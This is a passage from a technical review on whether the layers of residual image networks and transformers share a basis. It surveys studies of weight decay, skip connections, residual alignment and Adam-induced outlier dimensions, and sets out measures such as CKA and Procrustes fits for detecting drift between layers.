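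dh/dp = −a·h + W(p)σ(h),

where σ applies ReLU and appends a constant 1. The term −a·h is a leak, which means that the skip connection loses a little of the state at every depth. They call a the effective depth.

They split the penalty into three parts. The first, the kinetic energy, grows with the square of the speed at which the states change. For a given route from input to output, it is smallest when the speed is constant, as in the one-matrix calculation above. The second, the cost of identity, measures the weights needed to write back what the leak removes. If the states have no negative entries and the layers have no biases, it equals the number of dimensions that the states occupy. The third depends on the route but not on the speed, and has little influence on the result.

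When the leak is strong, the cost of identity dominates. The optimal path then jumps quickly to a representation with few dimensions, changes slowly through most of the layers, and jumps again near the output. Jacot and Kaiser trained 50-layer networks on a function that squeezes 20 dimensions through 5, and the networks recovered the 5-dimensional bottleneck. The kinetic energy was close to zero inside the bottleneck and very large in the first layers. So a network trained with weight decay can still change abruptly at its ends, even with one matrix per layer.

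An ordinary skip connection has no leak, so the cost of identity disappears. But Jacot and Kaiser show that, without biases, a leak-free network with very large outputs is equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, rewards ever larger outputs, so they suggest that the effective depth may slowly increase during training. Their equations leave out normalization. A transformer normalizes its final state and can raise its output scores without increasing the norm of the residual stream, so the result may not carry over to language models.

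In *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, Gai and Zhang (2021) also consider explicit decay, but with two matrices per block. They treat the network as moving a cloud of data points from the inputs to the outputs. For a given number of layers, the energy of this movement is proportional to the sum over layers of the mean squared length of the writes. If the starting and final clouds are fixed but we can choose how to pair their points, the energy is smallest when the pairing minimizes the total squared distance and every point travels to its partner in a straight line at constant speed. This path is the geodesic in the title.

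Gai and Zhang prove that the energy is at most a constant times the weight penalty, so a small enough penalty guarantees a low energy. They assume that the input and output have the same dimension, that the depth is fixed, and that both the mean squared length of the states and the squared weights of each block are bounded.

However, the path with the lowest penalty need not have the lowest energy. In the two-matrix example, for states of length 1 in the rotating plane, spreading the turn over twelve layers instead of making it in one reduces the energy (the sum of the squared writes) from 2 to 0.21 but raises the penalty from 5.66 to 6.28.

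We also cannot use the geodesic to predict how weight decay would divide the 90-degree turn among the layers. When the points fill the whole space, any linear map that minimizes the total squared distance is a symmetric matrix, which stretches the space without rotating it. A network that followed the geodesic exactly therefore could not perform the turn.

*Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a smoothness result without a weight penalty. If a residual network starts training as a step-by-step approximation of a neural ODE, a differential equation in which depth plays the role of time, it remains one throughout training. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For unlimited training time, it also requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which prevents the gradient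 from vanishing while the loss is above its minimum. The paper shows that this condition holds for certain residual networks with sufficiently wide two-layer blocks.

This theorem applies to gradient descent from an initialization that is already smooth across layers. Standard initialization draws each layer's weights independently, so neighbouring layers start with unrelated weights. Smoothness also allows a large total drift. For example, the equation dh/dp = (π/2)Jh, where J is a quarter turn, changes the state smoothly at every depth but rotates the plane by 90 degrees between input and output.

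### Where strong decay concentrated the movement

Gai and Zhang also trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay and measured how the states moved through the blocks. One set of networks had ten residual blocks of equal width and classified the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 categories.

To measure how straight the paths were, they rescaled every write to length 1 and divided the number of blocks by the length of the writes' sum. A straight path scores 1, and ten steps at right angles to one another score 3.16. For the transport match, they paired inputs with outputs to minimize the total squared distance and counted how often an input was paired with its own output.

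| Decay coefficient | Test accuracy | Line-shape score | Share of movement in the last four blocks | Transport match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 3.47 | 28% | 0.205 |
| 0.0005 | 43.2% | 3.50 | 31% | 0.963 |
| 0.001 | 44.1% | 3.73 | 30% | 0.822 |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 2.26 | 55% | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 59.7% | 2.01 | 85% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 52.1% | 2.13 | 81% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 2.45 | 99% | 0.005 |

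(The paper assigns the movement shares to a different, four-stage design, but they cover ten blocks and so appear to belong to this one.)

At the decay strength with the best test accuracy, the last four blocks account for 85 percent of the movement, compared with 40 percent if it were even, and the first four account for less than 4 percent. This is strong evidence against the idea that more decay always spreads change more evenly. It is consistent with the two-matrix calculation, but that does not explain why the movement ends up in the late blocks. The shares compare absolute distances, so they may exaggerate how much the direction of the state changes in the late blocks if the states are longer there.

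Stronger decay made the paths straighter, up to a point. A score of 2.01 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.16 between the writes of different blocks, a clear change from about −0.02 without decay, but the paths are still far from straight. A five-block network on MNIST had much straighter paths, with a score of 1.12. In the four-stage networks, which reached 94 to 96 percent accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, the score fell from 1.40 without decay to 1.18 at a coefficient of 0.001, then rose to 1.87 at 0.01.

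The transport match collapsed at the same decay strengths that straightened the paths, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that decay moves the network toward the geodesic. Part of the drop may come from the measure. If decay pulls the outputs of a class close together, many ways of pairing inputs with outputs have almost the same total distance, and the pairing with the smallest total may no longer match each input to its own output.

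We can't determine from any of these measures whether a probe would transfer. If every state moved in a straight line from h to Rh, the path would score a perfect 1 even though every feature in the plane had turned by 90 degrees. A network that added new content in a different direction at each block would score poorly even if its old features stayed in place.

A direct test would train the same model at several decay strengths, fit probes at each layer, and apply them at the other layers. It would also have to separate rotation from new content and compare models with similar losses. None of the studies discussed here does this, though Gai and Zhang's experiments come closest. The link mentioned earlier between decay and the alignment of some neighbouring layers does not replace such a test.

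### Weight alignment without decay

Neighbouring layers can align their strongest weight directions without weight decay. Jeong and colleagues list no weight decay for any of the networks they trained, and their digit classifiers with skip connections and ReLU had a continuity of 0.959. When they switched to gradient descent with momentum, these networks scored 0.933 and the linear ones 0.075. In convolutional networks with ReLU, trained on CIFAR-10, continuity was 0.671 with skip connections and 0.383 without them.

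Weight decay might still raise the continuity score even if it does not reduce drift, because it shrinks the random starting weights by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at every step. Large starting weights can hide the alignment of the updates, and continuity rose when Jeong and colleagues made them smaller. If continuity rose with decay, we could not conclude that features were moving less between layers, because the random part of the weights might just have faded.

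### Normalization, embeddings and AdamW

In a transformer, the size of a write relative to the stream matters more than its absolute size. If we halve the embeddings and all the writes, every state becomes half as long but keeps its direction. Normalization removes this difference before each block and before the unembedding, so the predictions barely change. Weight decay that shrinks the embeddings and writes by the same factor therefore has no effect on basis drift.

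Embeddings are weights too, and decay may shrink them faster than the matrices that write to the residual stream. If a token's embedding has length 10 and the first write has length 5 at a right angle to it, the write turns the state by 27 degrees. Halving only the write reduces the turn to 14 degrees, but halving only the embedding increases it to 45. Rare tokens may be affected most, because in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the embedding of a token absent from a batch gets no gradient, while decay can continue to shrink it.

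In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained matched language models with and without weight decay and found that attention-head outputs were consistently smaller with it. This is some evidence that decay reduces the absolute size of writes to the residual stream, but the comparison does not show whether the outputs also became smaller relative to the stream.

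Their models with decay used AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. If we add a squared-weight penalty to the loss, ordinary Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW instead subtracts ηλW in a separate step, called decoupled weight decay, so all weights shrink at the same rate. The penalty calculation and both theories of explicit decay assume that training minimizes the loss plus (λ/2)‖W‖², but AdamW does not minimize this sum.

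AdamW also need not remove a useless rotation completely. Consider a weight whose gradient is pure noise. Adam's rescaling gives it random updates of size roughly η, which balance the decay when the weight's typical size is about √(η/2λ). For their models with up to eight layers, Bali and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, which gives a typical size of 0.022. The starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.035, so by this rough estimate a weight that does nothing useful keeps more than half its initial size. Even without noise, decay would take about 69,000 steps to halve the weight.

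### Attention heads in different training runs

Bali and colleagues tested whether models trained from different random seeds develop the same attention heads. They trained 26 configurations, half with Adam and no weight decay, and half with AdamW. They used 50 seeds per configuration for models with two, four or eight layers, and five for a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small.

A head's stability score is the similarity between its attention patterns on 100 prompts and those of the closest-matching head in the same layer of another model, averaged over all the other models. By this measure, AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but the gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Prediction quality hardly changed. In the 12-layer comparison, the learning rate was also twice as high with AdamW, so weight decay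 may not account for all of the difference. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers.

This result compares the same layer across different models, but basis drift happens between layers of a single model. An attention pattern is also a table of weights between tokens and contains no directions in the stream. Two models could have identical attention patterns in every layer even if the stream's basis rotated between layers in only one of them.

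The same study compared the residual streams of models trained from different seeds, layer by layer. The streams were more similar than the attention heads, and the choice between Adam and AdamW had no major effect. The study measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which depends on how a model's states for different inputs relate to one another. Rotating all of one model's states together does not change CKA, so it would not have revealed a difference in rotation between models with and without weight decay.

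## Residual image networks: refinement within stages, new bases between them

The idea that layers refine a shared representation comes from work on image classifiers. However, most image ResNets have several residual streams in a row, and a direction found in one may not exist in the next.

### Stages and channels

A convolutional network represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a vector whose coordinates are called channels. A convolution computes new channels from the old ones at a position and its neighbours, using the same weights at every position. A residual block computes its write with two or three convolutions, and the skip connection adds it to the block's input channel by channel.

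He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, grouped these blocks into stages. Their 34-layer network for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, has four:

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 3 |

Within a stage, every position has its own residual stream, and the earlier reasons for expecting a shared basis apply. Any renumbering of the channels must be the same for every block in the stage, just as a rotation must be the same across a whole network.

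### Where the identity path ends

At a stage boundary, the old state no longer has the same shape as the new write, so the network cannot simply add them. The usual solution is a projection,

y = F(x) + W_s x,

where W_s is a learned matrix that the network applies at every second position in each direction. Between the first two stages above, the state shrinks from 200,704 numbers to 100,352, so the projection cannot carry everything across.

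W_s, unlike an ordinary skip connection, has weights that can absorb a change of basis. We can renumber the second stage's channels without renumbering the first stage's if we reorder the rows of W_s and adjust the second stage's weights to match. Channel 17 before the boundary therefore has no special connection to channel 17 after it. A probe from the first stage also has the wrong number of weights for the second. We can still follow a feature's encoding direction e through the skip path, where it arrives as W_s e.

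He and colleagues also tried a boundary without a learned projection. It keeps every second position, copies the old channels unchanged and fills the new ones with zeros. The old channels then continue into the next stage, so whether a basis can continue between stages depends on the type of shortcut. *Deep Pyramidal Residual Networks* (2016) describes a zero-padded shortcut as a mixture of a residual network and a plain one, because the added channels contain only the block's output. In the 34-layer network, zero-padding gave an ImageNet error of 25.0 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for projections. He and colleagues used zero-padding in all their CIFAR-10 networks.

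In a third version, every skip connection had a projection, so each block could move the old content to a new basis. The error was 24.2 percent, so a network of this depth does not need a fixed basis to work well. But in a very deep network, projections can do harm. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) put a learned projection on every skip connection of a 110-layer network, and its CIFAR-10 error rose from 6.6 to 12.2 percent. The training error rose too, even though the projections could have learned to copy their input, so the problem was optimization.

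### ReLU on the path or inside the block

The 2015 design applies ReLU after the addition:

h(l+1) = ReLU(h(l) + F(h(l))).

ReLU keeps every channel nonnegative after each block, so the state is not always the sum of the writes. Suppose a channel holds 2, one block writes −3 and the next writes +1. ReLU resets the channel to 0 after the first write, so it ends at 1, whereas a plain sum would give 0. A block can erase what a channel encodes but cannot store the opposite as a negative value. The channels are also a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each one separately.

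The 2016 design, known as pre-activation, moves ReLU and batch normalization to the start of the block. Batch normalization rescales each channel using its average and spread over many images, then applies a learned scale and offset. Nothing on the skip path now alters the state, so within a stage the state is exactly the stage's starting state plus the writes. Channels can hold negative values, but they are still privileged because each block normalizes them and applies ReLU before mixing them. The learned offsets differ between blocks, so a channel can keep its place in the basis while its ReLU threshold changes, and a value that is set to zero in one block may pass through in the next.

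Pre-activation reduced the CIFAR-10 error only from 6.61 to 6.37 percent at 110 layers, but from 7.61 to 4.92 percent at 1,001 layers. He and colleagues observed that in shallower networks, training adjusted the weights so that the sums were more often above zero, where ReLU does not change them. The older design, which applies ReLU after each addition, therefore probably behaves much like a plain sum at moderate depth.

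### Deleting and swapping blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer pre-activation network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. They removed the residual branch of one block at a time, left its skip connection in place and tested the network without retraining. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, though deleting the blocks at stage boundaries reduced performance modestly. With ten blocks missing, the error was about 20 percent. By contrast, deleting any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

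They also swapped random pairs of blocks whose dimensions matched, but did not move the boundary blocks. The error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. Veit and colleagues explain both results by treating the network as a collection of 2⁵⁴ paths, since a signal can pass through each block or skip it. Deleting one block leaves half of the paths intact.

We would expect the VGG result if the layers had no shared basis, because each layer can number its output channels in any order, and only the next layer's weights are adapted to that order. The ResNet results are evidence against a large change of basis at any single block the network can do without. If such a block had rotated most of the state by a large angle, deleting it would have left every later block with inputs in the wrong orientation.

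Small changes of basis could still add up. Suppose that twelve identical blocks each rotate the same plane by 5 degrees, so that the first and last bases differ by 60 degrees. Deleting one block leaves the final state only 5 degrees from the intended one, a cosine similarity of 0.996. Swapping two blocks changes nothing. A network can therefore tolerate deletion and reordering even though a probe trained on its first block would fail at its last.

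### The origin of iterative inference

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the level of representation changes only between stages, with the first block of a stage making a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks improving it. The usual view at the time was that each layer computes a new and more abstract representation, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that deleting layers can be harmless.

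They define "preserving feature identity" channel by channel. If A_i is the value toward which channel i converges and a_i^k is its value after block k, the condition is

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0,

where the average is over images. They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images in a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three stages the average error was close to zero, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, with three blocks, underestimated the values.

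This is weaker evidence for a shared basis than it appears, because a channel's average error would still be zero if it encoded fur after one block and wheels after another with the same average value. Greff and colleagues also averaged the errors over channels and positions, so positive and negative errors could cancel. The shrinking standard deviation could simply reflect that fewer writes remain toward the end of a stage. Correlating each channel's early and late values across images would be more informative.

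Greff and colleagues also reproduce more direct but much smaller-scale evidence from a 2017 visualization study by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, which follows one channel through the three blocks of the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. After the first block, the nine image patches that activate the channel most are three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine are highlights. The channel becomes more selective but still responds mainly to highlights, as expected if the blocks refine features in a shared basis.

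### Early change and late refinement

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a different definition, based on the loss. For a small write,

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h,

so a block reduces the loss if its write points against the gradient. They measured the cosine between the two in four kinds of ResNet and found it negative throughout, especially in later blocks.

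In the last block of a 110-layer network, the cosine was about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the effect is real. But a cosine of −0.1 accounts for only 1 percent of the write's squared length. A block could also reduce the loss by adding new content, so this kind of refinement does not require old features to keep their directions.

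The size of the writes depended on the architecture. In two designs without projections, the first few blocks changed the state most, with writes up to twice as long as the state. Deleting the first block was catastrophic in both. In the other two designs, which had projections between stages, early blocks changed the state less and deleting them did less damage. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that projections cause much of the change in representation, and that early blocks take over this role when there are no projections. If so, relying on a probe from the first block is risky even in a network with a constant number of channels.

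They also applied the final classifier after every block in the last stage, the only one where the dimensions match, and accuracy rose gradually with depth. This tests a shared basis more directly than deletion does, because the same readout has to work on earlier states. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) traces the logit lens and tuned lens for language models to this view of layers as successive updates to a prediction.

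In another experiment, the blocks of each stage shared one set of convolution weights from the fifth block onward. Training went badly until each block got its own batch normalization. The 110-layer network then had an error of 6.62 percent, compared with 6.13 percent for an ordinary one with three times as many parameters. Batch normalization rescales and shifts channels but does not mix them, so a network can reach nearly the same accuracy when the later blocks of each stage mix channels with the same weights. This does not show that blocks with separate weights learn to mix channels in the same way.

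### Residual alignment

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the blocks themselves. For a given image, they approximated each block, without its skip connection, by its Jacobian J(i), which describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. The singular value decomposition of J(i) is U(i)S(i)V(i)ᵀ, with the input directions in V(i) and the output directions in U(i).

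To compare blocks i and j, Li and Papyan calculated U(j)ᵀJ(i)V(j) from the 30 strongest directions of block j. The result is diagonal if block i acts along the same directions without mixing them. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, almost every pair within a stage produced a clear diagonal, which was absent before training. The network has 16 blocks, with a projection in the ninth. Li and Papyan show the first eight and last seven separately, so their result does not show that a basis continues across the projection.

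They also report that the input and output directions match each other. The Jacobian then has the form USUᵀ, which stretches the state along fixed axes without rotating it. In the simplest case, with two classes, all the Jacobians share a single direction u, and the strength of block i is 1/i. The factors (1 + 1/1), (1 + 1/2) and so on multiply to k before block k, which gives

h(k) = h(1) + (k − 1)(u·h(1))u.

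The state moves along a straight line in equal steps. A readout perpendicular to u returns exactly its old value, and one along u returns k times its old value. A feature encoded at 45 degrees to u tilts toward u, and by k = 4 it is only 14 degrees away.

The evidence that the blocks don't rotate the state is less complete. Li and Papyan check that the matrix remains diagonal when they swap U(j) and V(j). But the twelve 5-degree rotations described above would also give a nearly diagonal matrix, with negative entries instead of positive ones. Comparing U(j) directly with V(j) would separate the two cases more clearly. Each class's average state does grow much longer with depth, which rotation alone cannot explain.

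The alignment also covers few directions. In fully connected networks, the Jacobians had at most as many strong directions as there were classes, which is 10 out of 512 for CIFAR-10. When Li and Papyan trained on 4, 6 or 8 classes, the aligned subspace was smaller. These results are good evidence that layers share a basis for the information that separates classes, but other features could change direction between layers without affecting the results.

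Without skip connections, the alignment between blocks disappeared. This test used fully connected networks with eight blocks, because a 16-block version without them failed to train. The blocks may still have had something in common. Without skip connections, each layer can have its own ordering of neurons, so two blocks that perform the same operation can have unrelated singular vectors.

Li and Papyan trained their convolutional networks with a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the value used for the original ResNets. They report that strong decay strengthens the alignment. They also prove that an idealized two-class model has an optimal solution in which the Jacobians are aligned and equally strong. The model penalizes the squared entries of each Jacobian directly, as in the earlier one-matrix calculation, so the proof does not carry over to real blocks, which have at least two matrices.

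Li and Papyan's equal steps can be reconciled with Gai and Zhang's finding that strong decay concentrated movement in the late blocks, because the equal spacing applies roughly to the later blocks. In Li and Papyan's plot of a 16-block network, only about ten states are distinguishable, and the rest crowd together near the start. Both studies are consistent with early blocks that move the state very little.

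More recent evidence from weights is mixed. In the digit classifiers that Jeong and colleagues trained in 2026, the input directions of neighbouring layers were nearly the same, but the strongest output direction of one layer had an average cosine of 0.56 with the strongest input direction of the next. Their networks had no weight decay, and they note that Jacobians and weight matrices can differ when a block is nonlinear. The close match between input and output directions may therefore depend on how Li and Papyan trained their networks, or appear only in the Jacobians.

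## How to measure drift without being misled

Rotated old content and added new content can produce the same measurement, so much of the evidence so far could be explained by either. To separate them, we can record the states of the same tokens at two layers and fit a rotation from the earlier states to the later ones. Before fitting, we should inspect the states' means, lengths and outlier dimensions, since any of these can hide a rotation. We should then test the fit on new text and compare it with both the assumption that nothing moved and a random control.

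### Paired states

Let X and Y be N × d matrices containing the states of the same N tokens at the earlier and later layers, respectively. In each matrix, row i is the state of token i, and each column is one of the stream's d coordinates. Both states should come from the same point within a layer, such as just after the MLP's output is added to the stream.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) averages the states over each passage of up to 512 tokens. This is enough for comparing whole models, but it removes most of the differences between tokens within a passage. A feature such as the tense of a single verb could change direction with little effect on the average.

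The first token of a passage needs separate treatment because its state can be far longer than the others. Gahtan and colleagues report that it reaches about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 times in Mistral-7B, but at most 2.7 times in three OLMo-2 models. In a passage of 512 tokens, a state 310 times as long as the rest contributes more than 99 percent of the total squared length, so a least-squares fit would describe little besides that token.

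### Five measures

We subtract each layer's mean from its states before applying the formulas below. ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖* is the sum of A's singular values.

| Measure | Formula | Changes that leave a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | average over tokens of xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖‖yᵢ‖) | lengthening or shortening any state |
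| Covariance similarity | ⟨XᵀX, YᵀY⟩ / (‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖) | shuffling the tokens, reversing every state, rotating among directions of equal variance |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖) | any rotation, one overall change of scale |
| Procrustes fit | ‖XᵀY‖*² / (‖X‖²‖Y‖²) | any rotation, one overall change of scale |
| Affine fit | 1 − min ‖XM + b − Y‖² / ‖Y‖² | any linear map, including one that erases features |

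Cosine similarity is the only one of the five that compares each token's two states coordinate by coordinate. Covariance similarity, which Belrose and colleagues use, compares two tables of how the coordinates vary together, and these tables do not record which token is which. Its score is never negative, and it equals 1 even for completely unrelated states if the variance is equal in every direction.

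Linear CKA has an equivalent form that replaces XᵀX and YᵀY with XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between tokens. A rotation leaves these dot products unchanged, so CKA cannot detect it.

The Procrustes fit finds the rotation Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖². If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining error as ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*. The fit behind the score in the table also allows one overall scale. The score is an R², the share of the later states' variance that the fit explains. It is 1 whether the layer rotated the stream by 90 degrees or did nothing, so Q is needed to tell these cases apart.

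A simple no-motion baseline is the same score with Q fixed to the identity, which equals tr(XᵀY)² / (‖X‖²‖Y‖²) as long as the trace is positive. The difference between the two scores is how much the rotation adds.

An unrestricted affine fit replaces Q with any matrix M and adds a constant vector b, which is zero once both layers are centred. It can stretch, mix and delete directions as well as rotate them. If a layer erases a feature, the map from the earlier states to the later ones can still score 1 by setting that feature to zero. Fitting a second map from the later states back to the earlier ones reveals the loss, because the later states no longer contain the information needed to reconstruct the feature.

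### Four points and three kinds of change

Suppose X contains the centred points (2,0), (−2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and Y contains the same points rotated by 30 degrees. Every point then has a cosine of 0.866 with its old position. The diagonal entries are 8 and 2 in XᵀX, and 6.5 and 3.5 in YᵀY. The off-diagonal entries are 0 in XᵀX and 2.6 in YᵀY. The covariance similarity is (8 × 6.5 + 2 × 3.5) / 68, or about 0.868. Linear CKA and the Procrustes fit are both exactly 1.

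For comparison, the second column of the table below doubles each point's second coordinate instead of rotating the points. The third column keeps the old coordinates and adds a new one, equal to 1 for the first two points and −1 for the other two.

| Measure | Rotation by 30° | Stretching | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.866 | 1 | 0.801 |
| Covariance similarity | 0.868 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
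| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| R², no motion | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.714 |
| R², Procrustes fit | 1 | 0.900 | 0.714 |
| R², affine fit | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |

Either the rotation or the stretching could produce a covariance similarity of about 0.86, and either the rotation or the new coordinate could produce a cosine between 0.8 and 0.9. The last three rows distinguish all three cases. Allowing a rotation raises the score only in the first column, and allowing a general linear map raises it further only in the second. None of the fits can explain the new coordinate in the third column.

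Real layers often do several of these things at once, which makes them harder to separate. In the earlier example, copying a feature onto a second axis produced a fitted rotation of 16 degrees, although the old probe still worked. The unexplained part can also come from the token's own state, as in the third column, where the new coordinate is a nonlinear function of the old ones alone.

All of these fits give more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance and a layer moves it to a perpendicular axis. The no-motion score falls only from 1 to 0.998, but a probe for that feature stops working. A high overall score therefore can't replace a test of the direction we care about.

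### Means and outlier dimensions

If we give each of the four points a constant third coordinate of 10, the 30-degree rotation moves (2,0,10) to (1.73,1,10). Without centring, the cosine between these two vectors is 103.46 / 104, or about 0.995, which almost hides the rotation. Subtracting the mean removes the constant and restores the cosine to 0.866.

Centring does not help if the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is 10 for the first two points and −10 for the other two, and the first two coordinates again rotate by 30 degrees. The mean is already zero, but the covariance similarity is 0.9999 and the no-motion score is 0.993. CKA has the same weakness and would still be 0.9998 if a layer deleted the first two coordinates.

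Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance. They had to remove these dimensions to see how the rest of the residual stream changed with depth. When we compare two layers, we should remove the same coordinates from both and report the results with and without them. Deleting even one outlier dimension from the running model can badly damage its predictions, so these dimensions are more than noise.

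### Why some coordinates are special

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate of the residual stream with a very large value. We would expect a large feature to spread over many coordinates, because we can rotate the whole stream without changing the transformer's function. A network with an outlier dimension must therefore have a privileged basis, and something in its design or training must have produced it.

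Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in the test text. To avoid choosing a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features point in random directions, a state's coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A state with 1,023 such coordinates and one outlier 60 times their typical size would have a kurtosis of about 620.

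In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same states, it fell to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis much higher than 3 is good evidence for a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out.

To find the cause, they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike, which did not remove the outliers. Rounding errors from limited numerical precision were another possible cause, but rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss.

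The most informative experiment used two new models, trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers compute. In the second, each connection to the stream had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. Both models predicted text about as well as an ordinary one, so transformers do not need the outliers. The outliers seem to arise when many layers store their weights in the same coordinates.

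This left the Adam optimizer as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues call that conclusion provisional. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, notes that they reached it by elimination.

Because Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, its steps depend on the choice of axes. In the earlier example, it turned the gradient (2,1) into roughly (1,1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71,2.12), which Adam again turns into roughly (1,1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41,0), which points in a different direction from the first step. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes.

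*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies this argument to the residual stream. If two transformers differ only by a rotation of the stream, with compensating weights, gradient descent keeps their outputs identical throughout training, but Adam does not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrates a similar effect inside attention heads, where rotating the Q and K matrices together leaves the attention scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. Under Adam, they diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the products of their Q and K matrices differed by 56 percent. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam with one scaling factor shared by all coordinates, the pairs matched to within rounding error. This shows that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but not that Adam creates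 outliers in the stream.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested for outliers directly by training GPT-2 models of about 130 million parameters with different optimizers. One optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient of each weight matrix, computes Adam's step, and rotates the step back. Most of the models used a modified softmax, which lets an attention head attend to nothing, and a normalization with a single scale for all coordinates.

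| Optimizer and design | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, a separate scale for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The two gradient-descent models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, so their low kurtosis might have other causes. OrthoAdam is the better comparison, because it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses and reaches nearly the same perplexity. Its kurtosis of 3.0 is strong evidence that Adam's use of the weight coordinates contributes to the outliers.

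The last three rows show that Adam only partly explains the outliers. They returned with the ordinary softmax, and also when the normalization had a separate scale for each coordinate. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of later tokens in GPT-2 from 141.5 to 20.2, but lowered the first token's only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a Llama-style model, the kurtosis of later tokens did not fall until Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax.

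Adam may also benefit from the standard parameter axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of all their parameters together. Rotations within single layers do less harm. This may explain why OrthoAdam loses so little performance, since it rotates each weight matrix separately.

An outlier dimension can stay on the same coordinate through many layers, so high similarity between raw states may reflect only that persistence, even if the other directions have changed.

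### Growth of the stream

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of a typical token's state grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶) over the 36 layers. A component that no layer changes keeps its absolute length but shrinks to about a fifth of its original size relative to the whole state. A probe on the raw states therefore returns the same value at layer 41 as at layer 5, while a block, which normalizes the state first, receives a value about 80 percent smaller.

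Growth of the state can also lower the cosine without rotating old features. If every write is perpendicular to the current state, growth of 4.5 percent per layer requires a write 30 percent as long as the state, which turns the state by 17 degrees. After 36 layers, the cosine with the original state would be 1/4.9, or about 0.21, even though every old feature had kept its direction. If the writes instead pointed along the state, they would need to be only 4.5 percent of its length, and the cosine would stay at 1.

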